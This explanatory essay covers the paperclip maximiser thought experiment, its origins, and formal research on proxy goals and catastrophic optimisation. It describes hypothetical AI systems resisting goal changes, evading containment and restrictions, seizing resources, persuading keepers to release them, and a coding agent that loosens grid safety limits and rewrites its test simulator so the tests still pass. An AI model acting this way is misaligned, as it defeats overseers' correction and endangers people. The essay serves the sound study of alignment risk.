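# The paperclip maximiser, and whether a faster or a better superintelligence is more dangerous

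## What is the paperclip maximiser, and where does it come from?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine, far more intelligent than any person, whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the thought experiment, it uses up the Earth and everyone on it to make them. Philosophers and computer scientists use the story to explain how a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger people without bearing them any ill will. It has become a standard example in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a web forum devoted to such questions, explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because paperclips don't stir the feelings that curing cancer or winning a war would.

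### Bostrom's scenario

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in two passages of about a sentence each in a short 2003 conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The first is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, where he argues that machines need not have humanlike motives. A machine might have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel, or it might have a single arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. In the second, a few pages later, he describes how such a machine could come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine starts transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing ...".

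The paper has no paperclip company and no manager giving a careless order, though retellings often add them. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a biographical account of Bostrom, someone sets the system to improve a paperclip factory's output.

Bostrom's paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify, because it was good only at chess. Neither does the scientific community, which Bostrom thinks is too loosely joined to count as one intellect, since you cannot hold a conversation with it. The breadth matters to the story because somebody would switch off a machine that was brilliant only at bending wire. Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could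 thwart any attempt to stop it. Even if its keepers confined it to an isolated computer with a text screen, it might talk them into letting it out.

The machine would refuse to change its goal because an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If its highest goal is X, and turning itself into something that wants Y would make X less likely, it has no reason to do so. Bostrom finds this reassuring, since a machine that starts out friendly will not choose to stop being friendly. But by the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would not choose to stop pursuing paperclips. Bostrom notes that the argument may not apply to people, who have competing drives and perhaps no highest goal. It applies to a machine with an explicit goal structure and one clearly identified top goal, and he recommends building machines that way so that friendly ones stay friendly. If real AI systems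 lack such a structure, this step of the argument may not hold.

In the paper, Bostrom also warned of subtler failures, such as a "false utopia" that seems desirable now but turns out to lack something essential to human life. Yet he concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

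### Goals, means and proxies

What Bostrom's paper calls a top goal or supergoal is a final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older version of the wiki entry, imagines a maximiser of roughly human ability that earns money in order to buy paperclips. Money is then an instrumental goal. So is greater intelligence, which the machine would seek because a cleverer machine makes more paperclips. (The thesis that agents with very different final goals would all want much the same means is known as instrumental convergence.)

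Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry that he wrote with others, makes the final goal exact. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and, with Bostrom, one of the two people to whom writers usually credit the story. He scores a future by counting paperclips and multiplying by how long they last. If paperclip number 1 exists for t₁ seconds, number 2 for t₂ seconds and so on, the value of that future to the machine is

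U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

added up over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip that lasts a year is worth as much as 365 that last a day, so the machine has a reason to guard its old paperclips as well as to make new ones. The billionth adds as much as the first, and at no number would the machine have enough. Human feelings do not appear in the sum. Nor does the machine have to be a perfect reasoner. Whenever it has worked out the consequences of two actions, it prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips.

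This is literal optimisation, which means pursuing a goal exactly as stated and as far as possible, whatever its author intended. On SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superintelligence, Keith Henson suggested that a machine might instead start to think about what paperclips are for. It could then move from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, which do a better job, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic storage. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, replied by asking why any of this would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. People want paperclips to hold sheets of paper together, but nobody included that purpose in the machine's goal.

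This gap arises because what designers want is usually hard to measure, so they give the machine a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what they want. A manufacturer that wants profit might tell a machine to maximise the number of paperclips it makes, which is a fair guide to profit as long as customers keep buying. LessWrong gives the example of a machine told to increase the number of smiles, as a proxy for human happiness. It could reconfigure every human face to smile, or cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

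### Wiener's bottle factory

The worry behind the paperclip maximiser is much older than the example itself. Norbert Wiener (1960) set out a good part of it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He was struck that programs that learned to play checkers could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, and he took this as proof that a machine can escape its maker's full control.

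Wiener used stories about magic to illustrate what might follow. He observed that magic in such tales is literal-minded. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, cannot stop it, and is close to drowning when the master comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the boy and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The man wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away.

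His own example, which involves no magic, is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is closer to the paperclip maximiser than the monkey's paw is, because it has no stopping point, whereas the paw stops after delivering exactly £200. The factory's output is also a proxy objective for the owner's profit.

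Wiener's most serious case was nuclear war. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Their makers would have to train them on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

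In these examples Wiener combined two dangers, that a machine will follow its instructions literally and that it will act too fast for anyone to correct. He pointed out that the apprentice would have drowned if he had first had to look up the right spell in his master's library. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they cannot step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Such a machine can be dangerous without being cleverer than they are, if it finishes before they understand what it is doing. Wiener's factory owner could stop the machines as soon as he learned of the unsold bottles, but Bostrom's programmers might see their mistake on the first day and still be unable to undo it, because the machine would outwit them.

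### Who thought of the paperclips?

Bostrom made the core of the argument, without the paperclips, four years before his paper. He and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. In March 1999 another member, Billy Brown, wrote that he could not see an all-powerful machine caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. In *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Bostrom (1999) asked why not. He argued that if the machine were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead, unless we had been wise enough to make sure that it was ethical. Yudkowsky later made the point with paperclips, in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) printed and answered on his blog. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine does not hate you, but "you're made out of atoms that it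 can use to make paperclips".

The earliest known mention of the paperclip example seems to be Yudkowsky's. People who have searched the Extropians archive report a post of 11 March 2003 in which he referred in passing to a hostile intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips, as if readers already knew the example. The conference at which Bostrom presented his paper opened in Baden-Baden on 28 July that year. It is unclear who had the idea first, because academics usually submit such papers months ahead and Bostrom may have written his before March. His paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works, on other matters, and credits nobody for the paperclips.

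Yudkowsky said in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message he remembered sending, but no one appears to have found it. It could still turn up, since the searches have not been exhaustive. One dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4 to June 2004, missing Yudkowsky's reply to Henson from that February.

The LessWrong wiki's account of the idea's origin has changed twice. It first read "First described by Bostrom (2003)", then traced the idea to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and finally credited Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians list. The last version fits the reported post of March 2003. The conversations are plausible but undocumented. Yudkowsky probably wrote the earliest surviving mention and Bostrom the earliest full scenario, but both read the same mailing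 list, so either could easily have got the idea from the other.

### A wrong goal, or a goal nobody chose

The dispute over credit matters more if the two men meant different things by the story, and according to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that they did.

Most people take the paperclip maximiser to be a machine with the wrong instructions. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun calls it a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence". Bostrom's version fits that description, because his programmers make a big mistake in the goal system. When the goal that designers give a machine differs from what they want, researchers call it outer misalignment.

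In the version Yudkowsky says he had in mind, the designers never mention paperclips. They give the machine some other goal, perhaps a good one, but its internal workings produce a different aim that looks random to a human being. Tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips happen to satisfy that aim using the least material. Researchers call it inner misalignment when a machine ends up with a different goal from the one its designers gave it. LessWrong renamed the machine the "squiggle maximiser" so that people wouldn't picture actual paperclips.

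Suppose that the designers reward a machine for every smile and it comes to want smiles. It has learned to want exactly what they rewarded, but they rewarded the wrong thing. This is outer misalignment. Now suppose that they somehow manage to reward it only for real happiness. Happy people smile, so a machine that wants smiles may behave throughout its training just like one that wants happiness, and the designers cannot tell from its behaviour which they have made. If it wants smiles, the misalignment is inner, and the designers could not have prevented it by rewording the goal.

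It is hard to confirm that this was the original lesson. In a 2004 reply to Henson, Yudkowsky remarked that people who want something besides paperclips should not build "a paperclip optimization process", which sounds like a warning about what to build. If anything, the remark is evidence against his later account, but it was an aside in an argument about something else, so it cannot refute that account.

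Strictly speaking, literal optimisation describes outer misalignment, where a machine follows a stated goal to the letter. Nobody stated the squiggle maximiser's goal, which arose by accident in training. But both machines pursue their goals as far as they can, so the result is the same for the people in the way.

How far a machine can pursue its goal depends on how capable it is, and Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence outperforms people by thinking faster or by thinking better. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking. Which would be more dangerous with the wrong goal, and would either be more likely to have human values in the first place?

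## Why would pursuing a harmless goal to the letter end in catastrophe?

A wrong goal is worth worrying about only if pursuing it would do serious harm, and making paperclips sounds harmless. The argument that pursuing this goal would end in catastrophe has four steps.

It starts with the goal itself, which has no upper limit, so success never gives the machine a reason to stop.

The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal calls for some of the same means. In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early list of these, including self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. A machine can't make paperclips once it is switched off, and it can make more of them with more steel, energy and computers. Nobler goals carry much the same risk. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research,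 suggested that a machine set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over all of the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) describes this as an older and less trivial version of the paperclip problem.

The machine then competes with people for resources. According to the argument set out in *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024), almost anything in the environment is useful as raw material, and people need their bodies and their environment to survive. Because people would object to losing either, the machine also has a reason to act against them before they can resist.

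Finally, nothing in the goal restrains the machine. A machine whose goal also included protecting food supplies would leave farmland alone, but a proxy objective omits most of what people value. Kovarik and colleagues attribute this omission to the difficulty of defining concepts such as "happiness", or even "being alive", in terms of fundamental physics, which makes them hard to write into a formal goal.

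Instrumental convergence alone doesn't show that the machine would seize anything. A carmaker also benefits from more steel, but it buys the steel because stealing it would be risky and costly. The paperclip maximiser takes what it needs only if taking serves its goal better than trading. The catastrophe therefore depends on how powerful the machine is compared with everyone else, and Bostrom supposes that it has no rival.

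### Goals with a limit

Replacing the unlimited goal with a finite one would not necessarily make the machine stop, as Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that its goal is to make at least a million paperclips, and it builds a factory and makes a million. A machine that reasons in probabilities never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or have false memories of making the paperclips. Since it has no other goal, it has reason to do anything that reduces the remaining doubt, such as making another billion paperclips.

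Changing the goal to exactly a million paperclips rules out spares, which would spoil the count, but the machine can still go on building instruments to count the paperclips and computers to look for flaws in its own reasoning. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, makes the same point with a goal of only ten paperclips. Bostrom calls this failure infrastructure profusion, in which a machine turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

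An example with invented numbers shows why the machine doesn't stop. Suppose success is worth 1 to it and failure 0. After the first count there is one chance in 1,000 that the number is wrong, and each recount cuts that chance to a tenth. The first recount raises the machine's expected score by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the third by 0.000009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the machine gives up nothing to get them. Now suppose that it also cares about something else, and loses 0.0001 of that with each recount. It recounts once and stops, because a second recount would lose it more than it gained. Similarly, most people stop checking that they have locked the front door because they have other things to do.

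A limit on the number of paperclips therefore doesn't limit effort, though a deadline comes closer to doing so. A machine told to make a million paperclips by midnight gains nothing from counting them at one in the morning, because it can no longer change how many it made by midnight. It still has a reason to acquire resources before the deadline. A short deadline leaves little time for that, though a faster machine could do more in the same time.

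Asking the machine to be only 95% sure that it has met its goal removes the need for endless checking, but it doesn't rule out catastrophe. A plan that covers the planet with counting equipment would also meet the 95% standard, and the goal gives the machine no reason to prefer a small factory. Adding a number to the goal is therefore not enough to make it safe, though a safe limited goal may still be possible.

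### A world with 99 units

A small example shows how the steps fit together, and why the harm might come late. Suppose that a world contains 99 units of resources. People start with 4 units in paperclips, 25 in food and 25 in everything else they care about, and 45 units lie idle. The value of this world to people is

V = √clips + √food + √everything else

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times as much of something is worth only twice as much. The machine ignores V and maximises paperclips.

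| Stage | Clips | Food | Everything else | Idle | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 12 |
| Idle resources used up | 49 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 17 |
| Machine takes from both other uses | 81 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Almost everything is clips | 97 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11.85 |
| End | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.95 |

While idle resources last, the machine makes people better off. At 49 units of clips, their wellbeing is close to 17.23, the highest possible in this world, which would take 33 units in each use. Anyone who judged the machine by its results at that point would conclude that its goal was nearly right. But the machine has no reason to stop, and from then on every new clip uses resources taken from food or something else. Taking the first unit of food lowers people's wellbeing by 0.10, while the extra clips raise it by only 0.07. By the last unit of food, the loss has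 grown to 1 and the gain has shrunk to 0.05.

The example understates the harm of losing food. Because the formula adds the three uses together, clips can make up for food, so a world with no food at all still scores 9.95, only 17% below the start, even though real people in it would be dead. The example also overstates the danger, because it gives nobody a chance to notice that value has peaked and switch the machine off, which would have made the machine a great success.

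### Goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this pattern is general under some assumptions. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. It improves the world step by step, as measured by its proxy, until it can improve it no further.

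Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the world would not yet have settled. This is why food falls to its minimum in the 99-unit world.

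The lowest possible level might be tolerable, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. Their second theorem identifies when it must be disastrous. Choose any level of value, however low. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, full optimisation of the proxy will take people below that level. This guarantee holds for every incomplete proxy if, and only if, gains in some attributes cannot make up for unlimited losses in others. (In mathematical terms, the achievable states worth at least any given amount must form a closed and bounded set.)

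Two changes to the 99-unit world show what the condition does. If natural logarithms replace the square roots, every tenfold cut in food lowers value by the same amount. Value then starts at 7.8 and rises to 10.3 as the idle resources are used up. It falls to −9.2 when food and everything else are down to a thousandth of a unit each, and it keeps falling without limit as they shrink further. If people instead always value a unit of clips exactly as much as the unit of food it replaces, the machine can replace all the food without making anyone worse off, and the guarantee fails. So the disaster depends on the fact that people need some of everything.

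Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a system that chooses what users of a website see. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they give the system only two of the four to maximise. Whichever two they choose, overall value rises, levels off and then falls.

All this assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine can go on producing value if people update the proxy regularly, based on how the machine has allocated resources so far. In the 99-unit world, people could give it a new goal once it had 49 units of clips. But the robot in this model accepts any proxy people give it, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would resist any change to its goal, so the remedy works only if people can keep the machine correctable.

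### Goals that leave nothing out

Perhaps designers could give a machine a proxy goal that mentions everything people care about, even if it gets some details wrong. A 2026 review by Neth praised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result but objected that it ignored such proxies. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports this objection and examines such proxies along with two other cases. In each case, researchers train a machine until its values pass some test of similarity to human values. They then deploy it, and its power to optimise grows without limit. A goal is catastrophic if the world's value to people then falls to its lowest possible level.

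In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of possible states, and the test limits the share of states on which the machine and people disagree. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People score the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if one train turns needlessly, and 0 if they crash. A machine might give the first three outcomes the same scores but score the crash 1.

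How much this matters depends on how hard the machine optimises. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe weights each outcome's initial probability by e^(k × score), where k is its optimising power. If all four outcomes are equally likely to begin with, the chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, 70% when k is 10, and more than 99% when k is 50.

Even a stricter test can let a catastrophic goal through, because misjudging a single state can be enough to cause catastrophe. A junction with 20 switches has over a million states, and unless people regard some of them as perfect, the test would have to rule out disagreement about even one. If people do regard some as perfect, the test can be looser, since a catastrophic goal would have to misjudge all of those as well. When the states form a continuous range, no test of this kind is strict enough. However little disagreement it permits,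 a goal can pass by matching human values almost everywhere, yet have a narrow spike in the value it assigns at the worst possible state.

The last case answers Neth's objection. The machine cares about every attribute that people care about, but trades them off at different rates than people do. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Such a machine ends at a point where it could not increase one attribute without reducing another, but that may be the point people like least.

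Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems prove only that catastrophic goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the goal with a spike as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to suit people well. To estimate the danger, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple ones, but that isn't enough to identify them, because the many ways of measuring simplicity can give very different answers.

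In the 99-unit world, the outcome depends heavily on the kind of mistake the machine makes. If it uses the same square roots as people do but gives clips twice the proper weight, it puts 66 units into clips and 16.5 into each of the other uses. People then get a value of 16.2, not far below the best possible. Even if it gives clips ten times the proper weight, value ends at 11.8, about where it started. But if the machine overvalues clips by only 1% and adds up the units without accounting for falling returns, it puts all 99 into clips. That leaves nothing for food, even though the machine values food, and value drops to 9.95.

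A goal can be wrong without being dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This system is misaligned if any undesirable goal counts as misalignment, but it is hard to see why it would disempower humanity. A stricter definition, "rapid swamping", requires the machine to value some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity. People who argue that designers will never specify human values perfectly have not yet shown that machines will be misaligned in this stricter sense.

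Better tests might catch the more natural mistakes. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a family of proxies, each capturing one aspect of what designers want. The machine learns from some of them, and the designers check whether it does well on the others. This could expose a machine that ignores falling returns, if one of the unseen proxies covered scarcity, but it would probably miss a thin spike.

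### How much would designers have to tell it?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a goal must contain to be safe. They consider "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes rather than actions. Such an objective lets designers reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but because they don't specify the method, the machine may find one that nobody would have accepted.

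Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is a machine that knows nothing about the world or what people want, such as a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, and the world stays about as good as it was. The second is a superintelligent machine that pursues an arbitrary goal unrelated to human preferences. It skilfully rearranges the world into a state that is probably worthless to people. A catastrophe is any performance below a chosen threshold between these two levels, so it is worse than leaving the machine idle but need not involve human extinction.

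One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Random changes would do little damage, because getting a change accepted takes skill. A highly capable agent might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns. It could then loosen the safety limits that trigger them, creating a serious risk of blackout, and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still came out well. The designers could forbid this trick once they had seen it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

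Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on the information, measured in bits, that designers must supply to keep performance above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the average chance that a capable machine could bring about the easiest outcome to reach, if it tried. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and what a machine with an arbitrary goal would achieve. It roughly reflects the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the many alternatives the designers have to supply, because most particular outcomes will turn out to be unreachable. For the electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

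The formula does not always give numbers that large. If performance runs from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.001, and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits. The designers must then supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would hardly be prohibitive. D alone would reach a terabyte only if an arbitrary goal achieved a value so close to zero that writing it out would take trillions of digits. This is conceivable, because almost any random arrangement of matter is useless to people, but it is an assumption and not part of the proof.

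The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how bad one outcome is reveals nothing about the rest. But human values are related across outcomes, and a machine that understands the phrase "everyone is dead" needs only those three words to identify a vast number of bad ones. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes, where the machine can generalise perfectly within each cluster but not between clusters. They argue that specifying a safe goal would still take far too much information, at least if similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. If human values follow broad patterns across many clusters, designers might need to supply far less information than the theorem suggests.

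More hopefully, Marklund and colleagues find that the right limit on a machine's capability can make even a poor goal useful. However little information the designers supply, some proxy combined with some degree of restraint produces better results than leaving the machine idle. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and they model restraint as a penalty for straying from harmless behaviour. In the 99-unit world, the right limit would stop the machine from controlling more than 49 units, and people would keep a value of 17.

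Designers cannot use Goldilocks' Law to work out where the limit lies, or whether the proxy they have chosen is one of those that work. Developers already apply rough limits of this sort when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. However, a restrained machine with a good goal achieves less than it could have. Cross and colleagues favour a related design called a quantiliser, which picks from, say, the best 10% of available actions instead of always taking the best one, and so would seldom land on a thin spike.

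### Would other agents stop it?

In all these models, a single machine acts without opposition. Ng and colleagues argue that in a world with several powerful agents, two forces would limit paperclip production. Each additional paperclip would bring the machine a smaller reward, while the other agents would have more and more to lose and would bid more and more to stop it.

The proposal is a kind of auction in which every agent reports how much each possible decision is worth to it. The decision with the greatest total value wins, and each agent pays for whatever loss its participation causes the others. A machine that wanted to turn farmland into a paperclip factory would have to value the factory more than everyone else together valued the farmland.

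The first force does not apply to a true paperclip maximiser, whose gain from each extra paperclip never falls. That force would restrain a machine that made paperclips to sell, since customers eventually have enough of them. Ng and colleagues in effect give the machine a different goal, because they assume that it works for a reward from its environment and cannot tamper with that reward.

The second force is more promising. When x units of food remain in the 99-unit world, one more unit is worth about 1/(2√x) to people, or 0.1 when they have 25 units and 0.5 when they have one. Suppose the machine can pay up to 0.2 per unit. It buys food until 6.25 units are left, and then people outbid it. If the same happens with everything else, it ends up with 86.5 units of clips, and the value of the world to people is 14.3 instead of 9.95. If it can pay less than 0.1, it never gets beyond the idle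 resources. People's rising bids limit what the machine takes, so nobody has to put the value of food into its goal.

But the outcome depends on how much the machine can pay. At 5 per unit, it leaves people with a hundredth of a unit of food, and if it can just take the food, it doesn't have to pay at all. Ng and colleagues concede that their argument assumes agents have roughly equal power, and that if one superintelligent agent dominates all the others, production stops only when that agent wants it to. They add that such dominance could arise by design, by accident or because success leads to more success.

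The objection therefore fails against Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which has no rival. It works better as a reason to doubt that such a machine would ever exist. But a balance of power among machines would not automatically protect people. If one machine's goal is to make paperclips, another's is to make staples, and neither needs food, they might keep each other in check and still leave people with very little, unless people can also bid for resources.

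### Can anyone test the argument?

Kovarik and colleagues turn the claim behind the paperclip maximiser into a hypothesis that they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It holds that virtually any goal would result in human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and they stress that it would imply little on its own, since it leaves open whether anyone could build a machine that optimises so hard.

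Kovarik and colleagues ask what a formal model would have to contain before we could learn anything from it about whether pursuing a harmless goal to the letter would end in catastrophe. Things that matter to people, such as happiness or harm, cannot be basic ingredients of the model, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. The machine must be able to take apart almost anything in its world, and human extinction must be a possible outcome. The machine must also have some way to get around restrictions. They illustrate this with a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act on its behalf, build a helper that nobody has told to stay in the circle, or rub out the chalk.

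The 99-unit world fails this test badly. Food is one of its basic ingredients, nobody in it can die, and there are no restrictions for the machine to evade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model likewise starts from a list of things people value. Models like these can show that the argument is coherent and that it relies on falling returns and scarce resources, but not that a real machine would cause human extinction.

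A model that met all the conditions would probably be too complicated to solve. It would also be hard to settle the question by experiment, because a direct test would mean building the machine that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if there is one. In that case, neither believers nor sceptics could prove their case.

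They concede that researchers might divide the question into parts and study each one separately. Researchers can already study some parts in existing systems, such as whether machines exploit gaps in their goals or gather resources not included in their instructions.

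## Would a superintelligence not understand what we meant?

A machine that could outwit all of humanity would have to understand people very well. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser must know what its keepers believe, fear and want to talk them into releasing it. It would then also know that nobody who asks for paperclips wants the world turned into them. The story therefore seems to need a machine that is brilliant at planning but bad at understanding its own instructions, and several critics have concluded that no such machine could exist.

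### Brilliant and obtuse at once

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised this objection in 2006 against Yudkowsky's example of a machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He pointed out that such a machine would be clever enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned the objection into an argument about design. He imagines a machine with the goal of making people happy, which decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward, whether they like it or not. Its programmers protest that its reasoning can go wrong and that this plan is a perfect example. Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are fuzzy, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. The scenario therefore works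 only if the machine replies that it doesn't care and treats its conclusions as certain while knowing that they are not. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

Loosemore expects a machine with this contradiction in its design to notice it and rebuild itself to take more context into account. One version of his essay calls the rebuilt machine safe, while another, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, calls it only "(probably) safer". No single line of its code would contain its goal. Instead, many small elements would adjust to one another until they satisfied as many weak constraints as possible. Loosemore says that about seven billion people already have minds of this kind, and that nobody has built a general intelligence of the rigid, logical kind.

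Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more practical objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations don't hand important decisions to an untried system, so a machine that took its orders too literally would fail at some minor job long before anyone gave it a major one. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. They also think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

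Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a mind with one rigid goal could not be clever. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could check them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. Living things cope because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant. Heylighen argues that a machine that valued only paperclips would lack this filter and could not even list the possible obstacles to its plan, such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

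But chess programs face the same 10⁸⁸ sequences and still beat every human player. They examine a tiny fraction of the possibilities, using estimates of which positions tend to lead to a win. Heylighen is right that a mind needs some way to judge what is relevant, but a chess program judges relevance by what helps it win, and a paperclip maximiser could judge it by what helps it make paperclips. And the machine only has to deal with the serious obstacles.

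### Knowing what people want, and wanting it

The standard reply to the objection is that the machine would understand what we meant, but that understanding wouldn't make it do what we meant. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* begins with the Outcome Pump, a device that understands nothing and resets time whenever events fail to match the outcome its user has specified. As a safeguard, it has a Regret Button, and it gives an enormous negative score to any future in which the user presses it. The user wants his mother out of a burning building. When things go wrong, he reaches for the button, but a flaming beam falls and kills him. That future scores well because he never pressed the button. A human rescuer who already cares about the people involved needs no Regret Button.

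In *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger (2013) supposes that a superintelligence does understand exactly what we meant. It still has no reason to do it unless it already wants to do what we mean, so somebody has to build that desire into it. Bensinger saw a problem of timing, because the machine is not yet clever enough to interpret the goal for the programmers while they are writing it. By the time it is, it will judge any correction by the goal it already has.

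People can also understand what someone wants without being motivated to do it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what the legislature intended by a rule and use that knowledge to help a client get around it.

A machine's code is what makes it want anything, so there is no separate agent inside it to read the code and decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky, as Loosemore quotes him, suspected that people like Hibbard were imagining such an agent, a ghost in the machine that receives its own code as a set of instructions.

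Whether this disposes of the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility depends largely on what the nanny's goal refers to. Suppose its goal is a high score from a particular piece of software that recognises happiness. If the programmers say that the drip will kill the patients and so lower the score, it should listen, because it could be wrong about that. If they say they meant something else by happiness, it can agree and carry on without contradicting itself. The programmers made a mistake in choosing the goal, but the machine hasn't misunderstood it. Now suppose its goal is to bring about whatever the programmers mean by happiness. Their protest is then evidence that the plan fails by the machine's own standard. Loosemore's argument works for this second machine, but it doesn't show that designers will build it.

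Yudkowsky thought it an extremely good idea to include code that checks the machine's motives against the programmers' intentions. He warned, however, that a machine trying to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they were satisfied. Loosemore found this odd, since a machine that is supposed to ask before acting should ask before it rewires anyone. Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind a goal of maximising satisfaction, which could give the machine a reason to rewire them, and Loosemore a rule against acting without approval, which would forbid it. Even with the rule, the machine could try to talk the programmers into approving, so they would have to decide what counts as fair persuasion.

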